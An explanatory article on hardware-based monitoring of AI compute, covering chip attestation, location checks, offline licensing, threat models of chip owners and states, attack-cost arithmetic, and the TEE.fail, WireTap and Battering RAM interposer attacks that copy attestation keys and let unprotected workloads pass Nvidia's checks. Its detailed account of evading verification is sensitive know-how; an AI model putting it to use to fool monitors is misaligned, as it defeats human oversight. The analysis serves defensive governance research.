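# Hardware-based AI monitoring: attacks by well-resourced adversaries and leakage of sensitive information

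## What hardware-based AI monitoring is and how a chip proves its state

Hardware-based AI monitoring uses computer chips, their firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and the sealed enclosures around them to check how people develop and run artificial intelligence. A chip in a data centre might report which country it is in, how many other chips it works with, how much computation it has done, which program or model it has loaded, or how a model scored on a safety test. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI hardware or its firmware that reports on or limits how the hardware is used. The chip owner is the company or state that physically holds the hardware, and the verifier is the regulator, treaty partner, auditor or customer who relies on the reports. Most of the difficulty arises because the owner may want the verifier to believe something false.

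Such mechanisms are already common outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives three examples: the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip to stop cheating.

### Why oversight starts with chips

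Building a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difference and adds that very few firms make the hardware, with Nvidia designing most of the chips, TSMC fabricating them and ASML supplying key manufacturing machines. It cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Developers can also count the individual arithmetic steps in a training run, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total roughly indicates how capable the resulting model could be.

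Regulators already rely on total training compute without a way to check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. But Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Export controls have a similar weakness. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

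The argument for hardware monitoring may weaken with time. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and newer training methods need much less communication between chips, which lets a developer spread one run over several sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari warns that if such methods keep scaling, large training runs could stop being easy to detect within a decade.

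### Four families of mechanism

O'Gara and colleagues sort the main proposals into four families: verifiable training and inference, verifiable cluster configuration, location verification and offline licensing. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing only engineering work), "requires R&D" (plausible, but without a working prototype) and "speculative".

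Verifiable training and inference covers reports about the work a chip does, where inference means running a model after training. In the simplest version, a meter on the chip counts operations or clock cycles and the chip signs the total. A harder task is to classify the workload, so that a verifier can tell AI training from a climate simulation. The hardest is to show that a developer avoided a forbidden dataset, or ran a required safety evaluation with a given result, without revealing code or data to the verifier. According to Ansari, existing classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody has systematically tested them against a user who disguises the work. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, already has counters for arithmetic, memory access and power, but its designers meant them for debugging,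 and firmware can access them. A meter that resists a hostile owner still requires research and development.

Detailed checks on a workload would probably rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. Confidential computing uses TEEs commercially on server processors and GPUs to protect data during processing. A bank, for example, can run a model on rented machines without showing its records to the cloud company. This protection is no longer restricted to a single GPU, which Ansari saw in April 2026 as the central limitation because frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran protected workloads across eight GPUs in one server and lost about 1–3%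 of speed for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection for whole racks of its newer Vera Rubin chips. Speed is therefore a much smaller objection than it was, but methods for giving outsiders true statements about a private computation that they can rely on are still undeveloped, and Ansari leaves this step in the R&D tier.

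Cluster configuration means which chips are connected to which. A verifier needs to know this because accurate totals from some chips are of little use if the owner leaves the others out. One design fixes a "pod" of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with each other. Another gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on its number of partners, which only an authority such as a regulator can raise. Operators already have software that displays a cluster's layout, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it would resist tampering. Limits built into the chips are speculative on Ansari's scale. One component of such limits has become available since 2025. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between them, and whoever hands out the keys could in principle decide how many chips may join. Even then, an owner who compromised a few chips could use them as a bridge between supposedly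 separate clusters, which is far easier than compromising every chip.

To verify a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari rated the software version near-term, and it is now moving into use. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool to combat smuggling, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks, was still a bill in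 mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Offline licensing goes beyond reporting by letting a chip work only while it holds a valid licence for a set amount of computation. When a meter shows that the allowance is used up, the chip slows down or stops. Each licence has the issuer's signature to prevent forgery, a running number to prevent reuse, and the identity of one device to prevent transfer to another. Intel already sells a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. Enforcing licences on an AI chip against its owner's wishes still requires R&D.

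In Ansari's ratings, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature. The tools regulators can deploy today are mostly administrative, such as billing records, inspections and export controls. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips.

### From secret key to signed report

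Nearly all of these proposals depend on attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software loaded on it. Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private key that is needed to sign a message and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

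Suppose a regulator has approved one version of a GPU's firmware, with the fingerprint 7F3A (real ones are much longer), and wants to know whether a GPU in a distant data centre is running it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how this check is done on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia publishes little of the design, so they relied partly on intercepting messages between the chip and its driver.

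At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into fuses on each chip, where only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate that authenticates the matching public key. The secret key and the chip's unchangeable start-up code form the chip's root of trust, on which all its other security claims depend.

When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and takes the firmware's fingerprint, called a measurement. It then combines the fused secret with such measurements to derive a second pair of keys. The private key in this pair, called the attestation key, signs the reports. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public key, which ties the new pair to this chip.

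The regulator's software now fetches the chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It discards the root certificate that the machine supplies and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a fake. It checks every signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia server to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of these keys, meaning declared them no longer trusted.

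The software requests the report only after that, and it should send a fresh random number with the request so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The GPU returns 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration, and signs the whole report with the attestation key. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a reference list that Nvidia publishes and signs. Suppose the list gives 7F3A for the firmware. The GPU passes if its record matches, but altered firmware would give a different value, such as C21E, and fail. If the owner changed that value to 7F3A in the report, the signature would no longer be valid.

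The result covers only what the GPU loaded at the start, not what it computed afterwards. It also does not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method for extending the chain to a training run, which the company EQTY Lab is developing. The hardware keys sign a record of the initial software together with a temporary key, and the temporary key signs all code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can match them against the signatures.

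### What the verifier takes on trust

A report that passes every check still depends on three assumptions: the key is secret, the measurement is true and the manufacturer is honest.

A valid signature shows only that someone had the attestation key. Anyone who copies the key can sign any report on any machine. In the location example, O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who extracts the key can load it onto a second device, leave that device in a permitted country to answer the challenges, and take the real chip elsewhere. The key on the server's main processor matters too, because Nvidia's confidential computing works only together with a TEE on that processor. Gu and colleagues list many published flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs.

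A measurement can also be false even when its signature is genuine. The fingerprint is right only if nobody bypassed the start-up code that took it, and a compute total is right only if the meter counted everything. The owner might also forward the verifier's request to a different chip that has not been tampered with and return that chip's answer. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that one of the challenges they met as attestation grew from single GPUs to racks was tying separate components into one trusted system to prevent such relay and substitution attacks.

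These checks also depend on trusting the manufacturer. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of the cloud software Kubernetes, uses the standard term "Endorser" for the manufacturer's role in vouching for the platform. In the H100 example, Nvidia installs the secret, controls the root certificate, writes the reference list and answers the question about revocation. If Nvidia kept a copy of a chip's secret, or approved firmware with a hidden function, every check would still pass. Outsiders can inspect only part of the system. With the H100's protected mode on, Gu and colleagues found 1,042 register fields that still returned values to the host computer, most of them without public documentation. This isn't evidence of a backdoor, but it means outsiders cannot rule one out. An American regulator may be content to trust Nvidia, but a rival state in a treaty with the United States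 probably would not be.

### The owner as attacker

Ordinary chip security protects the owner from outsiders, such as a thief who steals a phone or a hacker who wants a company's data. With monitoring, the users themselves could be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues put it, so the mechanism has to withstand attacks by people who physically possess the chip.

Confidential computing partly meets this need because it already treats the machine's operator as hostile. The attacker that Gu and colleagues describe can control the operating system, install other firmware, tap the connection between processor and GPU, and pull the GPU out of its slot. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring, because they consider these difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among those confidential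 computing keeps out, but they measured its speed and assumed it was secure.

This level of protection is reasonable for a cloud customer. The cloud company has a reputation to lose and little to gain from wrecking expensive GPUs to read one tenant's data. The customer, who controls the software inside the protected environment, also wants the protection to work. A chip owner under a treaty limit, by contrast, may have thousands of GPUs on its own premises and can afford to ruin some while practicing attacks. It may also write the software inside the protected environment, and it could gain a military or commercial lead from one undetected false report. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based records may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat them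 would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access. The security needed therefore depends on what the owner will spend and whether it minds being caught.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), developed for the British research funder ARIA, gives the most detailed proposal for defending against strong adversaries. Its flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts each AI chip, or a group of them, in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, which is small and auditable, checks the chip's workload against agreed rules and signs the result. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect and encrypt the data going in and out. It can also combine results from many devices into a single claim, for example that a model's training took less than an agreed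 number of FLOP. Petrie and Aarne argue that verifying past use requires only a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector see whether someone has opened or altered it. A binding promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases the keys when it detects an intrusion and, in the strictest version, permanently disables the chip. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it for backdoors. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security, and Ansari places the design in the R&D tier.

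## Defining the attacker and what counts as a successful attack

Every claim that a chip is secure assumes a certain kind of attacker, and it may not hold against a stronger one. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a monitor built into AI chips to catch attacks that flip bits in a model's stored parameters. The paper limits the monitor's guarantees to attackers who work through software or disturb the memory, including those who know everything about the model. It excludes attackers who probe the chip's wiring, compromise its trusted firmware or hide a malicious circuit in it during manufacture. A mechanism for a treaty between rival states would have to withstand all three of these attacks.

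A verifier also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the hardware only reports, the owner succeeds when the verifier believes a false report for long enough to matter. If the hardware enforces a limit, the owner succeeds when the chips exceed it, whether or not anyone notices. If the hardware protects a secret, the attacker succeeds as soon as a copy leaks.

### Money and the fear of discovery

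In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts in which a mechanism might have to work, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt their definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not mind being discovered. The term "adversary" here includes an ordinary company that tries to get around a regulation.

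Ansari sorts attackers into tiers by type of actor. Commercial actors, the lowest tier, want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack a mechanism's logic, for example by exploiting a bug in the code that checks licences or rearranging a workload to fool a classifier. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also use equipment that anyone can buy to carry out some physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to infer its keys. States have specialised laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari's standard for defending against companies and non-state groups is that cheating should cost more than complying. For states, the standard is that an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is also how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approaches nuclear material.

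In both schemes, attacks become more physical and more expensive as the stakes rise. Unlike the other scheme, Ansari's tiers do not separate attackers who fear exposure from those who don't, and for states this is the most important distinction. Evidence of tampering may deter a state that wants to stay in a treaty, but not one that has just announced it is leaving. Companies do not always belong in the mildest context either. Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. An attacker can also change category suddenly, for example when a government that has been cheating secretly decides to cheat openly.

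*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a circuit that stops a chip from working without regular authorisation. The main attacker in its threat model is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The harder case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips.

### Who attacks in each setting

Petrie and Aarne consider four settings for flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. The attackers differ as much in the number of people they can use as in the money they have.

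Under domestic oversight, a developer may be able to afford a serious attack but has few people it can trust to carry one out. Any employee might become a whistleblower, so Petrie and Aarne expect only a small group to take part. The group would have physical access to chips in the company's own data centres, or remote access through a cloud provider. It would prefer methods with an innocent explanation, such as exploiting a firmware flaw that the company could claim not to have known about, or an ambiguity in how the rules define a workload. It might also tamper with a few chips and report them as lost if an inspector asked for them. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to cheat on emissions tests. That deception lasted for years, so the risk of whistleblowing is too weak a restraint to support the expectation that only a small group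 would take part.

When a treaty requires verification, the attacker is a state. Its attack is covert almost by definition, since openly refusing to comply would already show the verifier that the state is in violation. Petrie and Aarne think such an operation could involve hundreds of specialists with advanced tools, because national security agencies do secret work on this scale. The state may also have helped design the hardware.

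Most of the restraint on a state attacker comes from other states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to watch rival AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour, penetrate foreign militaries, and search satellite images for unexplained new buildings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds random checks of individual chips, cameras in data centres and during transport, interviews with staff, and a channel for tips. Inspection can work even where attestation fails because, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues, most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

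Covert efforts can still grow very large. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An attacker will not tamper with a chip if there is an easier method, such as the false buyers allegedly used here.

Hardware meant to hold a state to future treaty limits must also withstand a state that openly breaks its promise. Because such a state no longer needs to hide anything, it could assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws and then set up a routine process for disabling the mechanism on one chip after another. Whistleblowers and seals are then much less useful, although other states can still retaliate. The verifier depends mainly on how long the hardware resists attack and whether it disables itself before the attack succeeds.

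In the fourth setting, the hardware protects a developer's secrets, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The chip owner wants the protection to succeed, and the attacker is an outside spy or a rogue employee. The owner can help with guards and access controls, which a verifier cannot count on when the owner is the suspect. But the attacker may be as capable as in any treaty setting. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities meant to withstand the most advanced states, using strictly separated systems and one-way data links, with limited connectivity and fixed software as the drawbacks.

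Even then, the chip may not be the easiest target, and better hardware would do little to stop an engineer from revealing secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers might steal the techniques behind AI models, as opposed to the weights. The experts consulted for the paper rated human spying and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability.

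### How many chips the attacker needs

The number of chips an attacker has to compromise depends largely on its goal. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state would need many to develop a forbidden frontier model. A few would be enough to fine-tune or run an existing model in forbidden ways, though rule-breaking on a larger scale would need more. An attacker might need only one to take a powerful model out of protected hardware. Petrie and Aarne put the number needed to evade licence limits in the thousands or millions.

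The same mechanism can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Petrie's off-switch aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it could succeed even if attackers regularly unlocked a few dozen. A limit on frontier training might still work despite those breaches, but a developer's secret would be exposed, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

Larger attacks are also harder to conceal. A company with 10,000 chips can plausibly say that three have gone missing, but it would struggle to explain the loss of 3,000.

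### What an attack costs

A simple model makes the effect of scale clearer:

total cost = fixed cost of finding an attack + cost per device × number of devices

The fixed cost includes research, laboratory equipment and the chips that the attacker ruins while practising. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is $10 million and that applying the finished method costs $1,000 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $20 million in total. If each chip is worth $30,000, the attacker gains the use of $300 million of hardware. If applying the method costs $20,000 per chip instead, the total cost rises to $210 million, and the attack is still profitable, but much less so.

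| Chips unlocked | Value of the chips | Attack at $1,000 per chip | Attack at $20,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $10.001 million | $10.02 million |
| 100 | $3 million | $10.1 million | $12 million |
| 1,000 | $30 million | $11 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $20 million | $210 million |

If an attack has a fixed cost of $10 million and a chip sells for $30,000, the break-even point depends on the added cost of attacking each chip. At $1,000 per chip, the attack breaks even at about 345 chips, and at $20,000 per chip, it breaks even at 1,000. An attacker who wants only a little extra computing power would do better to buy it. Someone stealing a model's weights would compare the $10 million with the value of the model, and the price of the chip would hardly matter.

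Petrie and Aarne note that scaling up a physical attack also depends on its success rate and the time each chip takes. Failures can cost more than the work itself. Suppose the method costs $1,000 per chip but destroys half the chips, which the owner could otherwise have sold or used lawfully. To get 10,000 unlocked chips, the owner must attack 20,000, spending $20 million and losing $300 million of hardware. Adding the $10 million fixed cost brings the total to $330 million, more than the unlocked chips are worth. This supports designing hardware to destroy itself when someone tampers with it, even if a skilled attacker sometimes gets past the sensors.

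Time matters most to an attacker with few people. If each chip takes one specialist a working day, five trusted employees would need eight years to process 10,000 chips. A state with 200 specialists could finish in ten weeks.

Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Under the model, this seems true only if the work is extremely expensive. Petrie's hypothetical $1 billion project could easily afford the $210 million attack. The cost per chip would have to reach $99,000, more than three times the assumed price of the chip, for an attack on 10,000 chips to exhaust the project's budget.

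Petrie's design is meant to make each chip hard to unlock. It scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential operation, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to include protection against voltage disturbances and power measurements. If Ansari is right, the circuits would have to be larger, or they would be easier to defeat than Petrie assumes.

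The calculations above all assume that the attacker must repeat the work on every chip, but an attacker who can copy a key may not have to. Suppose the owner spends the same $10 million on research and $20,000 on extracting an attestation key from one chip, and the verifier accepts reports signed with that key from any machine. Copying the key costs almost nothing, so the total stays at about $10.02 million whether the key is used on ten machines or 10,000. Raising the cost of opening a chip from $1,000 to $20,000 therefore adds only $19,000 to this attack, compared with $190 million for an attack that opens 10,000 chips separately.

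Attackers may not need to open a chip to extract its secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. An authority's licence-signing key is an even better target, because a thief could issue unlimited licences to every chip that accepts that key.

The remedy is to make the attacker repeat the work for each device. If every chip has its own key and the verifier rejects a second machine with the same identity, one stolen key can impersonate only one chip. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, which needs only a public key to check its licences. For the authority's private keys, Petrie recommends that several independent parties sign together and that different batches of chips use different keys. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working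 paper from the Californian research institute MIRI, relies instead on guards, access controls and inspections of how devices are wired, so that signing keys are not the only defence.

Firmware flaws can invalidate the cost model in the same way, because an owner who finds one may be able to use it across an entire fleet. AI tools that help find such flaws would also reduce the fixed cost.

### When a mechanism is secure enough

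Petrie and Aarne argue that a mechanism need not withstand every possible attack, as long as circumventing it would cost most actors more than they would gain in most circumstances. Inspections, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers can add to the cost. This argument works well for domestic regulation, because a company's gain is mostly commercial and a regulator can impose penalties to match. In the example above, a one-in-three chance of a $1 billion fine would add about $333 million to the expected cost of the $20 million attack, making it a bad investment.

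The Biological Weapons Convention has been proposed as a precedent for states, on the grounds that surprise inspections made secret violations more costly. It is a poor example because the convention has no regular system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The case better supports the main objection to the "secure enough" argument, which is that a state may value evasion at far more than it has to spend to achieve it.

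Aarne and Petrie examine this problem with a simple game between two rival blocs. Each bloc either keeps an AI agreement or secretly breaks it, and once one discovers a violation, both abandon the agreement and race. The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth U, losing it is worth 0, and there is a probability p that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. If q is the chance that the first to cheat would win, provided there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by cheating as long as

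U × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as reasonable values. The agreement is then stable if the cheater's chance of winning, q, is below 74%. They think monitoring could achieve this, because fast detection would leave the cheater only a small head start and keep q close to 50%. At U = 2 the limit falls to 56%, and they call cheating "extremely tempting" at such values, although a greater fear of catastrophe could compensate. They add that U could be as high as 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. The limit would then be 11%, and even instant detection would not be enough.

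This condition does not include the price of a chip or the cost of an attack. A state that expects to win a decisive advantage will not be deterred by a cost of $210 million, and probably not by one ten times as large. Against such a state, a high cost per device helps mainly because expensive attacks tend to take longer and involve more people, so they are more likely to be noticed. A verifier should therefore estimate how far a state could get before being detected, as well as how much it would have to spend.

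The game uses guessed values and treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, and that allowing for this could make cheating more attractive in some cases.

The game also gives a reason to hold hardware that enforces rules to a higher standard than hardware that only reports. If two states have agreed only to verification and one cheats, the other still has unrestricted chips and can respond at once, though the race that follows may be especially fast and dangerous. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that finds a reliable way to bypass them gains a larger lead, because its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie expect physical tampering to produce such a lead slowly, one chip at a time. A firmware flaw could produce it very quickly, and they think that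 possibility alone might make states less willing to sign.

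## Testing attestation against an owner with physical access

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that a hobbyist could copy the keys behind a server's attestation with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. The attack uses an interposer, a device placed between the server's processor and its memory to record the signals that pass between them. The processor stays intact, so an owner can practise without ruining expensive chips.

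### What the attack obtained

The team tested the main server TEEs: Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine (the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents). The Intel server had a fifth-generation Xeon processor, and the AMD server had a Zen 5 processor. Both used DDR5, the current type of server memory, on which nobody had shown such an attack before.

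*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Their 2020 attack worked out what a protected program was doing from the memory addresses it used. Chuang and colleagues avoided most of that cost by buying outdated signal recorders. Chuang's figure leaves out the server and the expert work behind the method, but later attackers can start from the published result instead of repeating the research.

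The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as its owner normally does. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) described the whole attack as taking three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

On the Intel server, the team extracted the machine's certification key by recording a single signing operation. Intel certifies one such key for each server, and that key is used to certify the attestation keys the server creates. Anyone with a copy can create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without using a TEE. The server had "UpToDate" status, Intel's label for a fully trusted machine, so accepting only updated machines would not have protected a verifier.

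Rejecting a second machine with the same key would force the owner to repeat the attack on every server, but five trusted employees could do this for 10,000 GPUs in about six weeks. This estimate assumes eight GPUs per server, or 1,250 servers, and one hour per server to fit the device, run the attack and remove the device.

The AMD result was narrower. Zen 5 has a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software that manages the server, but it did not stop the interposer, which reads the wires directly. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine. These keys belonged to a customer's program and were not the ones AMD's hardware uses to sign attestation reports. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) later described how to extract the secret behind those attestation keys from an older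 AMD processor with software alone.

Chuang and colleagues also examined services that relied on TEEs, including Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. Secret kept one master key in the TEE of every server that validated its transactions, so one compromised server was enough to break the confidentiality of the whole network. An AI developer who puts the same model weights, or the same key for decrypting them, on thousands of servers has the same problem.

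### The weakness in deterministic encryption

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for memory, and the encryption key stays on the chip. TEE.fail exploited the fact that this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. It did not break the cipher or find the key.

Suppose a protected program records votes one after another at a single memory address, and the encryption turns "yes" into 9C41 and "no" into 27E0. Someone watching the memory traffic sees:

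9C41, 27E0, 9C41, 9C41

The observer cannot decrypt the votes but can tell that the first, third and fourth were the same. If the first was the observer's own "yes", the third and fourth were also "yes". Signing a message makes a processor read certain stored values repeatedly, in an order that depends on the secret key. An observer who recognises the values can work out the key from that order.

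Adding a counter removes the pattern. In the first version of SGX, each 64-byte block of memory had its own version number, which changed whenever the processor wrote new data. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula for this type of scheme:

ciphertext = data ⊕ E(address, version number)

Here E is the cipher's output under the secret key, and ⊕ combines it with the data bit by bit. Every write has a new version number, so the four votes might now appear as 9C41, 5B07, E812 and 30DA, and the observer learns nothing from them.

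The version numbers also need protection, because otherwise an attacker could put back an old block of memory together with its old number, which is called a replay attack. For monitoring, this could matter as much as eavesdropping, because an owner might be able to restore last month's total if a usage meter kept its running total in unprotected memory. SGX originally prevented replay with a tree of counters. The lowest level protected the data, each higher level protected the one below it, and the top level was a few counters on the chip itself.

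The tree became a problem once Intel wanted TEEs to cover the memory of large servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021) that each additional level protects eight times as much memory but slows the processor, which has to fetch the extra counters. According to Chuang and colleagues, the aim was to go from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB. That 2,048-fold increase would have taken four more levels. The version numbers alone, at eight bytes for every 64 bytes of data, would have filled another 128 GB.

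Intel dropped the tree and its counters and switched to AES-XTS, an encryption method AMD also uses. This left only a small delay on each memory access. In exchange, Intel gave up protection against physical attackers who alter or replay data, as a comparison by Johnson and colleagues shows. A footnote adds that the new design keeps data secret only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who watches while the data changes, as an attacker with an interposer can. Intel had thus documented the weakness more than four years before TEE.fail, and the surprise in 2025 was how cheaply someone could exploit it.

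### Two attacks on older memory

Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out a few weeks earlier and worked on DDR4, the previous type of server memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers developed WireTap, which relied on the same repetition in the ciphertext, and then extended it into TEE.fail. WireTap's equipment also cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

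Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its interposer manipulates the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. This lets the attacker bypass the processor's access rules. KU Leuven says the device costs less than €50.

| Attack | Hardware tested | Equipment | What failed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
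| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory | Intel certification key; a customer's signing keys on AMD |

After the first two attacks, a verifier could have responded by accepting only servers with DDR5. That defense would have worked for only about four weeks, until a newer attack defeated it. Intel's notice on that attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), listed the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the later Xeon 6 as affected.

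KU Leuven also stated that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. This weakens one argument for relying on inspections, which is that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Battering RAM uses an interposer that plugs into a memory slot and can be removed afterward. To detect it, a seal would have to cover the memory and the circuit board as well as the processor.

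### How an unprotected workload passed Nvidia's check

None of the three attacks touched a GPU, but TEE.fail defeated a check on GPUs. This was possible because Nvidia's confidential mode depends on the server processor, which *C8s* calls the "attestation trust anchor".

Normally the processor signs a report on the protected virtual machine, software inside that machine requests a second report from the GPU, and the verifier receives both. The verifier infers that the GPU is in the same server because approved software fetched its report. An owner who has copied Intel's certification key can sign a processor report that lists the approved software while running different software. That software can forward the verifier's request to a genuine GPU in another computer and return the GPU's report as if it came from the same server. Both signatures are valid and the verifier's random number is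 fresh, yet the owner did not need to steal a key from Nvidia.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. They tested two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from another computer, while the workloads ran without any TEE protection. The machine's operator could have read confidential questions that users sent to the chat application.

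From two valid reports, a verifier could still infer that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware had just answered from somewhere. But it could no longer infer that this GPU was in the server under inspection or had done the work, or that the approved software had run in a TEE. A developer could therefore put a valid signature on an invented training history if the signed record of a training run began with such a processor report, as in the method that Petrie and Aarne describe.

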